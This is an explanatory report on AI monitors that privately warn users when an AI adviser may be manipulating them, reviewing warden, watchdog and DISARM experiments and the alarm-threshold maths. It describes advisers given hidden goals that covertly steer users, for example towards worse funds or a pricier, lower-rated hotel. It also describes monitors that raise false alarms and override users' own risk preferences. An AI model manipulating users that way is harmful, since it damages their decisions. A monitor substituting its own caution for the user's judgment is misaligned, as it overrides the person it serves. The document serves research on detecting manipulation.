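# When a protective AI monitor imposes its own risk preferences on the user's decision

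## What is a protective monitor, and how can it have preferences of its own?

A protective monitor is a second AI system that watches a conversation between a person and an AI adviser and privately warns the person when the adviser appears to be manipulating them. The idea is recent and responds to a real concern, since people now ask chatbots about money, health and work, and the answers influence them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, which found that a Google model with a covert goal could change both what people believed and what they did. The person can't see the adviser's goal, so the monitor is meant to detect the manipulation for them.

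A monitor also influences the user. If it is more cautious than the user, its warnings can turn them away from a choice that suited them, even when the adviser was honest. The question is whether a monitor can detect manipulation without replacing the user's judgment with its own.

### The user, the adviser and the monitor

A user with a decision to make talks to an AI adviser, which may be honest or may have a hidden goal, such as selling whichever fund earns the broker the largest fee. The monitor is a second AI system that reads their conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version, called a warden. On each turn, the adviser writes to the user, the warden reads the conversation so far and either sends the user a private note or stays silent, and then the user replies. After the last turn, the user decides. The warden never writes to the adviser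 and cannot see the adviser's private reasoning. It is an off-the-shelf language model with about a page of instructions, so it keeps whatever leanings it picked up in training.

The warden also cannot stop a message from arriving, unlike a filter. Many monitors in AI safety research watch for a dangerous action, such as inserting a security hole into code, so that someone can block it. A filter that misfires removes honest advice, while a protective monitor that misfires leaves the advice on the screen and adds a note questioning it. The user can ignore the note, and in that sense keeps their autonomy. But the note is meant for users to act on sometimes, and they will not always judge correctly when to do so.

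Other designs give the user less information or present it differently. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) put an animated dog next to the chat window. When a classifier (a model that sorts messages into categories) detects a suspect pattern, the dog barks, names the pattern and asks the user to think again, but gives no verdict or recommendation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) attached small tags to the adviser's replies, which the user could open for an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it. The tags were drawn from the adviser's own hidden plan rather than from a detector, so the experiment bears on how to display warnings, not on how to find manipulation.

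In this literature, persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides it into rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence a person can weigh, and manipulation, which misrepresents information or exploits cognitive biases in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because the distinction depends on how the influence works, an adviser can rationally persuade someone to take a gamble or manipulate them into a sensible choice.

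### Expected value, risk aversion and two funds

A monitor can have "preferences" without wanting anything. In decision theory, a preference is closely tied to a tendency to choose one option over another. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, points out that the utility numbers economists assign to options merely describe such preferences and need not match anything the chooser would recognise. In this thin sense, a language model has a preference whenever its outputs consistently favour one option over another. The preference that matters most here is its attitude to risk.

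Suppose a user must choose between two funds. Fund A pays either 200 or 40, with equal probability. Fund B pays 100 for certain. An option's expected value is its average payoff, calculated by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Fund A's expected value is ½ × 200 + ½ × 40 = 120, and Fund B's is 100. A risk-neutral person considers only the expected value and chooses A. A risk-averse person will accept a lower expected value for a more certain result, and so may choose B.

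How much they will give up depends on how risk-averse they are, and economists often measure this with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion:

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(x) = ln x when γ = 1

Here x is the payoff and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The person picks the option with the higher average utility. When γ is 0, utility rises in proportion to money and the person is risk-neutral. As γ grows, the utility of each extra unit of money falls off faster, so going from 40 to 100 eventually adds more utility than going from 100 to 200. "Constant relative" means that only proportions matter, so doubling every payoff in the example would not change anyone's choice.

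When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and the average utility of Fund A is ½ ln 200 + ½ ln 40, or about 4.49, which is the logarithm of roughly 89. This person would swap Fund A for a certain 89, so they choose Fund B, which offers a certain 100. The choice flips at the coefficient where the average utility of A equals the utility of 100. Dividing both sides by 100^(1−γ) and simplifying gives 2^(1−γ) + 0.4^(1−γ) = 2, which holds at γ ≈ 0.65.

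| Coefficient γ | Certain sum worth as much as Fund A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 120 | A |
| 0.33 | 110 | A |
| 0.65 | 100 | either |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 89 | B |
| 2 | 67 | B |
| 7 | 45 | B |

Published estimates fall on both sides of the point where the choice switches between the funds. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and found an average coefficient of 0.33 for gains. Based on that coefficient alone, a person would choose Fund A, though the model also allows people to misweigh probabilities. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates that economists had inferred from patterns of consumption over time. After correcting for publication bias, they found a mean of 1 in economics contexts and 2 to 7 in finance contexts, which points to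 Fund B. The two studies used different methods and examined different behaviour, so one should not expect their results to agree. Still, a designer who wanted to give a monitor "the normal human attitude to risk" could cite credible research in support of either fund.

Neither choice is a mistake. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, permits both, and Stefánsson calls universal risk neutrality "neither empirically nor normatively plausible". The choice can depend on wealth as well as temperament. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells an example from Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote on the subject in 1738, in which a ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats may be well worth 9,000 ducats to a rich man but a foolish purchase for a pauper. The table treats the funds' payoffs as all the user has, but someone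 with logarithmic utility and another 50,000 in the bank would take Fund A, because the risk would be tiny relative to their wealth. Choosing B would be an error if the user had misread the odds or wanted the highest average return.

Two people may make the same cautious choice for different reasons. A second Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), on rivals to expected utility, describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but does not like to give up a guaranteed minimum. In the fund example, the first kind of person has little use for the extra money, while the second wants it but still dislikes the gamble. A monitor that has only the observation "the user seems nervous about Fund A" cannot determine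 which kind of person the user is, or whether the user is cautious at all or merely thinking aloud.

### How a monitor's preferences reach the decision

Suppose an honest adviser recommends Fund A to a user whose coefficient is 0.33. The adviser correctly explains that Fund A pays 20 more on average than Fund B, but pays only 40 half the time. Fund A is worth as much to this user as a guaranteed 110, so the advice is good. A monitor can still move the user to Fund B through where it sets its alarm threshold, what it counts as manipulation, or what it tells the user to do in its warning.

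The alarm threshold is how much evidence of manipulation a monitor requires before it warns. Say the user hesitates and the adviser repeats the point about the average. This could be pressure or patient explanation, and the monitor estimates a one-in-five chance of manipulation. Given the same evidence, a monitor with a threshold of one in two stays silent and the user takes A, while a monitor with a threshold of one in ten warns and the user may well retreat to B.

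Monitors differ greatly in how readily they warn. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested nine open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) as the classifier for their watchdog, on 90 turns each, 30 of which were meant to contain a manipulative pattern. One model gave 3 false alarms but missed 15 of the 30. Another missed none but gave 54 false alarms, so a user would have been warned about nearly every honest reply. Some of this spread reflects differences in sensitivity, meaning how well a model tells manipulative messages from honest ones. The model they chose, for example, gave 5 false alarms and missed 2 manipulative turns. But the two extremes mostly reflect different readiness to raise an alarm.

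A low threshold pushes the user away from whatever the adviser recommended, so it doesn't in itself favour safer choices. If the honest adviser had recommended Fund B, a false alarm might have pushed the user towards the gamble. The threshold starts to work like risk aversion when the monitor needs less evidence to warn about risky recommendations than about safe ones. That could easily happen unintentionally, since a designer who worries about users losing their savings will want the monitor to warn readily when somebody urges them to gamble.

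Adjusting the threshold will not help much if the monitor counts honest advice as manipulation. In the warden experiment, the monitor wrote some notes to users that framed an honest broker's interest in the best expected return as potentially manipulative. In one, it objected that the broker was "consistently emphasizing" the fund with the highest average. But an adviser who thinks Fund A is better will emphasise it. A monitor that treats this as a tactic can be certain of what the adviser wrote and still be wrong to judge it manipulative.

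The written criteria leave room for the monitor's own preferences. Wachowiak and colleagues told their warden to step in on signs such as false urgency, guilt, or pressure that escalates after the user resists, which a monitor can look for without any opinion about funds. They also listed the protected party "showing signs of being swayed inappropriately", and deciding what is inappropriate takes a view about the right choice. To a monitor with a coefficient of 2, a user who drifts from B to A is giving up a certain 100 for something worth 67, which looks very much like falling for a sales pitch. The watchdog's definitions are more concrete, but they could flag a fair description of the two funds. Its test for brand bias includes giving several sentences to one option and a single sentence to the other. One sentence is enough to say that Fund B pays 100 for certain, while a description of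 Fund A has to explain its two outcomes, their odds and their average.

People also disagree about the boundary, at least in subtle cases. When two researchers on the DISARM project independently labelled 100 of their adviser's replies, their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, at 0.01 to 0.11. Two coders in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.78 on whether a pattern was present, but they were using a shared codebook to look for five specific, scripted patterns, whereas Smith and colleagues had deliberately made the DISARM adviser's manipulation subtle. Narrow definitions get people to agree but may leave out much of what users need protecting from. Broad definitions include too much. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues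 that the popular test of whether an influence bypasses rationality catches innocent cases, such as ordinary trust in testimony, and still misses some real manipulation, such as peer pressure.

A monitor's preferences can also show in what its warning tells the user to do. Two monitors with the same threshold and the same definition could both react to the adviser's message about Fund A. One writes that the adviser has pressed the same point twice and asks whether the user has had time to think. The other writes that the adviser is pushing a gamble and that Fund B is the safer option. The first warning favors neither fund. The second gives investment advice, from a source the user has been told is on their side, without saying whose attitude to risk it assumes.

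The watchdog's alerts resemble the first note, while the warden's can resemble the second because its instructions call for two or three sentences of warning "with one concrete action". That action need not be cautious. In one conversation, where a manipulative broker was pushing an inferior fund, the warden told the user to "stick to your calculations on Expected Value". This was sound advice there because Wachowiak and colleagues had told participants to maximise their returns. But the same advice would push a user with a coefficient of 2, choosing between Fund A and Fund B, into a gamble they had good reason to refuse.

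Some evidence suggests that a warning's content affects how well it protects users. In simulations where language models played the users, manipulative advisers succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could write full notes than when it could only signal a risk. The full notes contained both an explanation and a recommended action, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. The comparison also probably overstates the effect on people, since the simulated users followed the warden far more closely than human participants did. Still, it suggests that reducing a warning to a bare alert, while leaving users freer of the monitor's opinions, may well make them easier to manipulate.

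## Do monitors change decisions when nobody is manipulating the user?

To see a monitor's side effects, researchers have to run it on an adviser with no hidden goal, so that any change the monitor causes is a side effect. This report calls that part of an experiment the honest-adviser condition. The warden is the only one of the three designs introduced above that has been tested this way.

Wachowiak and colleagues found that, with an honest adviser, users who had the warden made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often than users who didn't. This drop is small compared with the protection the warden gave against manipulative advisers, and the estimate is based on few decisions. The investment scenario is more informative than the average, because there the warden pulled some users away from the option with the highest expected value, much as in the fund example.

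### How the warden experiment worked

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each person made four decisions in random order, each with the help of an AI adviser. They hired one of two candidates, set the file permissions of a coding assistant, chose between a bold and a safe plan for a board meeting, and put money into one of three simulated funds. Two of each participant's four advisers, picked at random, were honest, and the other two had a hidden goal. Some participants had the warden in all four conversations and the rest had it in none.

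The honest advisers had instructions to be transparent, give clear facts and avoid pressure. For each scenario, the researchers defined a right decision, such as hiring the stronger candidate, and counted how often users made it. An ideal monitor would not change that count when the adviser was honest.

The warden raised the false alarms described below even though its instructions told it to avoid them. They told it to stay silent when a request looked routine, when the user was coping well, or when its concerns were "speculative rather than evidence-based". Other parts of the instructions worked against this guidance by casting the warden as a "security advisor" that looks out for "threats" and describing the adviser as an "external requester". In every note that Wachowiak and colleagues published from the experiment, the warden called the adviser "the external party", even when the adviser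 was an honest consultant helping the user to hire someone.

The format of the notes was also lopsided, because each note had to start with a risk rating of medium or high, followed by a warning. The warden had no format for telling the user that the adviser had made a good point, so it could leave the user's trust in the adviser intact only by sending no note.

### What changed in the four scenarios

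With manipulative advisers, the hidden goal succeeded in 65.4% of decisions without the warden and 30.4% with it. The table breaks this down by scenario and shows which way Wachowiak and colleagues saw choices move when the adviser was honest.

| Scenario | Manipulative adviser: fall in its success | Honest adviser: how users' choices moved |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 45 points | away from the fund with the highest expected value |
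| File access | 39 points | away from full folder access, usually towards something narrower |
| Board pitch | 38 points | towards the better plan, which was also the safer one |
| Hiring | 19 points (not statistically significant) | away from the stronger candidate |

The participants' stated goal in the investment scenario was to maximise returns, so they should have focused on the best expected return, as the honest broker did. Some worried about the worst case anyway, and the warden amplified that worry. The note quoted earlier included a complaint about the broker's emphasis on one fund and an objection to a leading question "designed to guide your response". Both were mistaken, because the broker had no hidden goal and was arguing for the fund that best served the participant's goal.

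In the hiring scenario, the warden made a different mistake. An honest consultant who thinks the user has picked the weaker candidate has to say so, but can only do it after the user has named a favourite. The warden treated this timing as a tactic, and one of its notes flagged the consultant for "introducing new doubts about your chosen candidate" just after the user had expressed a preference. Wachowiak and colleagues concluded that the warden too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering. A manipulative consultant also raises doubts at that moment, so the timing is weak evidence of manipulation. To tell the two apart, a monitor has to compare the candidates itself and judge whether the doubts are justified. The warden also protected users least in hiring, so the noticeable harm it did them there may have come with no benefit.

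In the file scenario, the honest assistant asked to read the user's website folder to find an illustration or a short biography. The warden objected that the scope was "too broad for simply finding an illustration" and suggested sharing the files themselves. Users with the warden granted access to the folder less often, but the researchers found from the transcripts that users had seldom refused outright. Most had offered to upload particular files or paste in the text. The scoring counts this as a failure for the honest assistant, but the user may have lost only a minute's work, and many security professionals would have given the same advice as the warden.

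The opposite happened in the board pitch, where users with the warden chose the better plan more often, even though the adviser was honest and needed no correction. The researchers do not explain why. The warden's notes may have made people look at the figures again, or users may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that they could trust the adviser.

### Is the warden cautious, or does it side with the user?

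The changes in users' decisions mostly fit a risk-averse warden, since users moved towards a better worst case, the safer plan and narrower permissions, but the warden's notes fit less well. Its advice to stick to expected value, quoted earlier, came when a manipulative broker was promoting a fund called Harbor by playing up its floor and ceiling, and it meant staying with a fund called Anchor. When an honest broker favoured Anchor, the warden found the emphasis on Anchor suspicious. In one of the board-pitch conversations, it warned that an honest colleague was "subtly but persistently steering you away from Plan-78". Plan-78 was the bold plan, so a monitor with a steady dislike of risk would have had no reason to complain.

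A simpler explanation is that the warden opposes whatever the adviser recommends. That would explain the two notes about Anchor and the one about Plan-78, but it fits poorly with the overall board-pitch results, where users ended up closer to the honest adviser's view.

The notes also suggest a third pattern, in which the warden sides with whatever the user already thinks. The user who heard the Harbor pitch had been arguing for Anchor, and the warden backed Anchor. The warden amplified worries about the worst case that users already had. In the hiring note, it defended a candidate the user had just chosen. The warden's instructions could produce this pattern, because they tell it to watch for a user who is being swayed. A user who never changes their mind shows no sign of being swayed, however good the reasons on the other side.

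If this is right, the warden protects the user's initial view. That helps when the view is sound and a manipulative adviser attacks it, but does harm when the view is wrong and an honest adviser has a reason to change it. This guess is based on eight published excerpts, four of them false alarms. A proper test would record users' preferences before the conversation starts.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) took such a measurement without a monitor in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Their 233 participants rated options before and after talking to an adviser that was either neutral or manipulative. With the neutral adviser, people switched to the best option in 32% of the financial cases and 28% of the emotional ones, such as deciding how to handle a conflict. A monitor that protects users' initial preferences from change could prevent those improvements.

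Even after talking to the neutral adviser, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of the emotional cases and 28% of the financial ones (the abstract gives 36%). So a monitor can't infer manipulation just because a user has changed their mind for the worse. This is another reason for experiments to include honest advisers, since without them experimenters can't tell how many bad decisions people would have made anyway.

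How to judge the investment result depends on which of these patterns is correct. If the monitor is itself risk-averse, it would push caution on users who have none. A monitor that sides with users instead amplifies whatever attitude toward risk they bring, which could help someone with savings at stake and a coefficient of risk aversion of 2. Amplifying that attitude was an error in this experiment only because participants had a stated goal that determined the right choice.

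### How far to trust the 8.6 points

Wachowiak and colleagues mainly studied protection against manipulation. They preregistered two hypotheses, both about manipulative advisers, and listed false alarms as an exploratory question. They tested whether the fall in manipulative advisers' success was statistically significant, but for the honest advisers in the human study they report the raw difference.

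The sample is also small. With 120 people and two honest advisers each, there were about 240 decisions with honest advisers, roughly 120 with the warden and 120 without. If 80% of users chose correctly without the warden, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the warden could have reduced correct choices by anywhere from zero to nearly 20 points. This calculation treats every decision as independent, though each person made two of them. The 35-point protective effect has a similar margin of error but is far larger than it. We can be fairly confident that the warden had a larger effect on decisions with manipulative advisers than on those with honest ones, but much less confident about the size of its effect with honest advisers.

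Results for any single scenario are even less certain. Each scenario had about 30 honest-adviser decisions per group, so one person choosing differently shifts the result by more than three percentage points. The accounts of what went wrong in hiring and investment rest largely on reading transcripts, which is a reasonable way to learn how a monitor fails but doesn't reliably show how often it does.

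An average can also hide changes that cancel out. The success rate rose in the board pitch scenario, so if all four scenarios count equally, it must have fallen by an average of more than 11 points in the other three. Changes can cancel out within a scenario too. If the warden talked three users out of the best fund and three others into it, the success rate would stay the same even though the warden had changed six people's decisions. The 8.6-point fall therefore measures the net loss of right answers, not how often the warden changed a decision.

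In the investment scenario, the experiment counted the fund with the highest expected value as the right answer. This was fair because it matched the goal participants were given, and it cleanly tests whether a monitor respects an assigned goal. But it doesn't show how the warden would affect people investing their own money, some of whom would have good reason to accept a lower average return for a better worst case. The experiment's scoring would count their choices as mistakes, and it would count a monitor that talked them into the riskier fund as an improvement.

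The setting probably exaggerates the problem in one respect. Every participant met two manipulative advisers in the same session, and because the order was random, many met one of them before an honest adviser. A justified warning about one adviser may well make people distrust the next, so part of the 8.6 points could be suspicion left over from an earlier conversation. But the setting also favors the warden, because half of the advisers were manipulative. If manipulation is rarer than that in ordinary use, false alarms would affect a much larger share of conversations.

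Asking users whether they like the monitor would not have revealed any of this. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 and its reliability and competence at 3.8. They gave these ratings before the researchers told them what the study was about, so they could not tell a false warning about an honest adviser from a correct warning about a manipulative one.

### Simulated users lost more

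Wachowiak and colleagues ran a much larger test in which language models played the user, the adviser and the warden. It covered 14 scenarios, including the four from the human study, and the main comparison used 9,408 conversations. The warden cut manipulative advisers' success by 22.3 percentage points, from 34.7% to 12.3%, and honest advisers' success by 14.8 points. With equal numbers of each kind of adviser, it prevented about 1.5 manipulative successes for every honest one, compared with about four in the human study.

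Both effects were statistically significant, so the simulations give stronger evidence than the human study that a side effect exists. They are a less reliable guide to its size, because the simulated users were more willing than people to follow the warden and no single model predicted human decisions well. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare warden designs, not to estimate how people will behave.

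In the simulations, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative advisers as about honest ones, so its strongest warnings were informative. But its medium-risk warnings were 15 points less common with manipulative advisers than with honest ones. A user who knew this should treat a medium-risk warning as slight evidence that the adviser is honest. Few users would read it that way, because it opens with the word "risk" and then describes a threat.

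How much a warden discouraged honest advice depended on the model. When the researchers compared small models from seven families, all of them reduced manipulation, but only some also reduced the success of honest advisers, so a monitor doesn't have to have this side effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B best balanced reducing manipulation with preserving honest advisers' success. Gemma 3 4B is tiny by current standards, so this balance doesn't seem to depend simply on how capable a model is.

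Two other results make it unclear how much of the protection came from detecting manipulation. In one test, the researchers replaced the warden with sceptical instructions to the simulated user, including the advice that it is "better to delay a decision than to grant something you're unsure about". This worked nearly as well as a warden, though several wardens did better. In addition, wardens no more capable than the user they protected cut manipulative success by 21.2 points, while wardens as capable as the manipulative adviser cut it by about 24. If protection depended on seeing through a clever adviser, one would expect a larger gap. The manipulation may have been easy to spot, or almost any warning to be careful may provide most of the protection.

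As described earlier, full notes worked better than a bare risk warning, which means the warden was doing more than making users nervous. This counts against the second explanation, at least as a complete account.

### Watchdog and DISARM had no honest advisers

The other two experiments produced large protective effects, but every participant in them talked to a manipulative adviser. In such an experiment, a monitor that warned about every message would also look excellent if its warnings led users to reject more of the adviser's suggestions. The results therefore can't distinguish a monitor that detects manipulation from one that makes people wary of all advice. Testing with an honest adviser would separate them, because the first monitor would stay quiet while the second would lead users to reject good advice.

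Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested their animated watchdog on 150 people, in five groups of 30. Everyone planned a trip to Paris and then researched a work presentation with a chatbot that made ten scripted attempts to steer them. One group had no help, two groups read a briefing about manipulative tactics beforehand, and two groups saw the dog's alerts during the chat. Without help, people went along with the chatbot's attempts 71.7% of the time. With alerts they could dismiss, they did so 53.7% of the time. When they had to type a reply to each alert, they did so 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate without help.

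The people who resisted manipulation more did not report noticing more of it. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted attempts. The group with dismissable alerts flagged 4.3% of those attempts, against 3.7% in the group without help, and afterwards rated manipulation as slightly less present, though not significantly so. If the alerts had made people generally warier, one would expect them to resist more without recognising more. Alternatively, people may have seen little point in flagging a message the monitor had already warned them about, but that doesn't explain the ratings afterwards. With 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in awareness.

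The scoring makes it even harder to tell protection from caution. For eight of the ten attempts, participants could accept or decline the chatbot's suggestion, and declining counted as resistance. But a manipulative message can contain a good suggestion. In the flattery script, for example, the chatbot was to compliment the user's taste and then suggest something. The compliment is meant to win the user over, but the museum the chatbot recommends may still be worth visiting. A user who declined everything would have scored as perfectly protected. The researchers also counted unanswered choices as resistance, so a user who gave up would in effect have scored the same way. At the last attempt in each task, 18% of the choices went unanswered.

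The most convincing result comes from a choice between two real hotels, where the chatbot praised the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the people without help (about 15) chose that hotel, compared with 13% (about 4) of those who had dismissable alerts. The alerts seem to have prevented a plainly worse choice, since probably few travellers want to pay more for a hotel that guests like less.

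Poonsiriwong and colleagues had some of the data needed to look for side effects. They added choices to neutral parts of the conversation so that participants wouldn't learn to associate every choice with a trick. In those parts, the chatbot was told to be helpful and had no manipulation script. The dog sometimes barked at neutral messages anyway, about four times per person in the group with dismissable alerts. The paper doesn't report what people chose at the neutral points. If participants with alerts turned down more of the chatbot's ordinary suggestions than those without, that would be evidence of general caution. It still wouldn't replace a condition with an honest adviser, because by then the chatbot had given participants good reasons to be wary of it. The researchers recognize the danger in principle, and call their monitor "a second layer of persuasion operating on the first".

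A general warning can have a large effect without a monitor. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that telling people that AI models may have motives to persuade them cut political persuasion by about half, with no significant effect on their trust in AI more broadly. The warning's effect on well-meant persuasion is still unknown, and the researchers want future work to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. In the watchdog experiment, the two groups that only read a briefing followed the chatbot's steer about 60% of the time, and neither differed significantly from the group with dismissable alerts. The experiment therefore does not establish that catching manipulation message by message works better than a briefing beforehand.

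However, general warnings don't always work. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot, and some saw a banner warning about its flattery. The more explicit banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice influenced them. People may stop noticing a banner that never changes, whereas an alert that appears at a particular message is harder to ignore. That would explain why live monitors can change behaviour where a label fails, but a change in behaviour doesn't show that the alert was correct, because a false alarm with the same timing may be just as persuasive.

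Smith and colleagues tested DISARM's tags and explanations on 488 people, the largest of the three samples. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice, and it tried to move them towards a harmful view. Those without tags moved 15.3 points towards that view on a 100-point scale, and those with tags moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Both groups had the same manipulative chatbot. After its third reply, everyone in the group with tags also saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, so the experiment doesn't show whether they acted on this general warning or the specific ones.

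People who saw the tags also rated the adviser lower on every quality the researchers asked about. On seven-point scales, they rated its intentions 1.5 points lower and its advice about a point less helpful, which is reasonable because the tags described its tactics and motives. But they also rated it a point less capable, although the tags made no claim about competence. Smith and colleagues point out that ratings of capability fell less than ratings of honesty or ethics, and take this to mean that people had mainly lost trust in how the adviser used its abilities. The drop could equally mean that a warning about one fault lowers people's opinion of the adviser overall. If so, a false alarm about one message would damage an honest adviser's reputation beyond that message.

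The distrust may have spread to AI assistants in general. At the end of the study, after learning what the adviser had been doing, both groups trusted AI assistants less than before. The drop was similar in both groups on three of the four questions. On the fourth, whether AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind, agreement fell by 0.43 points among people who had seen the tags and by 0.06 among those who had not.

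The harmful goals in this experiment could also make a monitor's caution look like protection. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, an adviser nudges someone who asks about managing money towards high-risk decisions. A risk-averse monitor would oppose this adviser simply because the advice is risky, and would still score well. To detect this bias, the experiment would also need an honest adviser who recommends a risk worth taking. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents in place of people, with both good and malicious advisers. Good advice had raised the agents' success rate by about 20 points, and the researchers judged their safeguard partly on whether it kept this benefit.

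Smith and colleagues could not have added an honest adviser without changing how DISARM works. The tags came from the manipulative adviser's own plan. An honest adviser has no such plan, so it would have received no tags, and the experiment could not have shown any false alarms. A monitor in ordinary use has to work from the conversation alone, and the independent classifier that the researchers tested agreed little with human readers. A detector like that would probably put the same persuasive tags on a good deal of honest advice.

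## Why does every alarm threshold contain a judgment about costs?

A monitor that has only the conversation as evidence will sometimes warn about an honest message, which is a false alarm, and sometimes stay silent about a manipulative one, which is a miss. Lowering the alarm threshold means fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide, openly or not, how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

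### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a monitor assigns probability p to a message being manipulative. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, each compared with the outcome if the monitor had been right.

If the monitor warns, it is wrong only when the message is honest. That has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of warning is (1 − p) × C_F. If the monitor stays silent, it is wrong only when the message is manipulative, so the expected cost of silence is p × C_M. Warning is the cheaper choice when

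p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

Adding p × C_F to both sides gives p × (C_F + C_M) > C_F, and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

warn when p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. The two monitors in the earlier fund example had these thresholds, so they agreed about the evidence but differed over how bad each error was relative to the other.

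The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold implies how bad someone considers each mistake relative to the other. Doctors use it this way, as Vickers, Cronin and colleagues explain in *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (2008). A man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds of cancer at that threshold are 20 to 80. Vickers and colleagues think a "very risk averse" man might want the biopsy at 10%, and they doubt that many men would require a 50% risk. Two men with the same test result and the same beliefs about it could choose differently because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

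For the two funds, we can calculate the costs from the user's attitude to risk. Suppose an honest adviser correctly describes Fund A as an even chance of 200 or 40. A manipulative adviser describes a worse fund in the same words, but that fund pays 200 only one time in four. Suppose also that a warning always sends the user to Fund B, which pays 100 for certain, and that without a warning they take the adviser's fund. A false alarm then costs the user the difference in utility between Fund A and Fund B, and a miss costs the difference between Fund B and the worse fund. The utility function from the first section gives these thresholds:

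| User's coefficient of risk aversion, γ | Probability of manipulation above which a warning helps |
|---|---|
| 0 (risk-neutral) | 0.50 |
| 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.65 or more | 0 (always warn) |

For the risk-neutral user, Fund A is worth 120 and the worse fund 80, so a false alarm and a miss each cost 20. As γ rises, the user loses less from a false alarm and more from a miss. At γ = 0.65, the user is indifferent between the two funds even when the adviser is honest, so a false alarm costs nothing.

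If the monitor estimates a one-in-five chance of manipulation, it should stay silent for the user with a coefficient of 0.33 and warn the user with 0.5. A monitor could therefore estimate that chance perfectly and still push people out of Fund A because its threshold suits someone more cautious than they are.

The instructions for the warden and the watchdog describe costs in words rather than numbers like these. Wachowiak and colleagues told the warden to leave routine requests alone because "you do not want to annoy the agent with false positives", where "the agent" is the user. They meant to discourage false alarms, but annoyance is a minor harm compared with being manipulated, and in the investment scenario a false alarm could lead the user to miss the best fund. In the watchdog's instructions, Poonsiriwong and colleagues defined harmful advice as encouraging people to disregard risks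 to health, safety, privacy or the environment, "including minor cases". That last phrase probably lowers the threshold, though by an unknown amount.

### Sensitivity and threshold are different things

A monitor may give many false alarms because it is bad at recognising manipulation, or because it recognises manipulation well but warns too readily. Signal detection theory measures how well a monitor recognises manipulation separately from how readily it warns.

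Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, use glaucoma to illustrate the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Glaucoma tends to raise the pressure in the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some patients and wrongly diagnose some healthy people. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the doctor needs a test on which healthy and diseased eyes overlap less.

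They also give an example from breast cancer screening. Without any change in the radiologist's skill at reading mammograms, lowering the threshold for further tests from a 5% to a 2% probability of cancer might find 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80. It would also send 50 of every 100 women without cancer for further tests instead of 20. By the rule above, the 5% threshold treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the 2% threshold treats it as 49 times as bad.

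For a protective monitor, the equivalent of eye pressure is how manipulative a message looks. The usual model has two bell curves of equal width, one for honest messages and one for manipulative messages. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c. A negative c means the monitor warns readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to warn. If H is the share of manipulative messages that draw a warning and F is the share of honest ones that do, then

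d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues published the figures needed to calculate d′ and c for their watchdog. In the group that could dismiss its alerts, each participant saw 28 messages from the chatbot, 10 of which were meant to contain a manipulative pattern. On average, the classifier missed 1.27 of those 10 and raised 4.07 alarms on the other 18. The hit rate H is therefore about 0.87 and the false-alarm rate F about 0.23, which makes d′ about 1.9 and c about −0.2. The paper reports neither d′ nor c, and these values are calculated from group averages. They indicate that the monitor was fairly sensitive and slightly inclined to warn.

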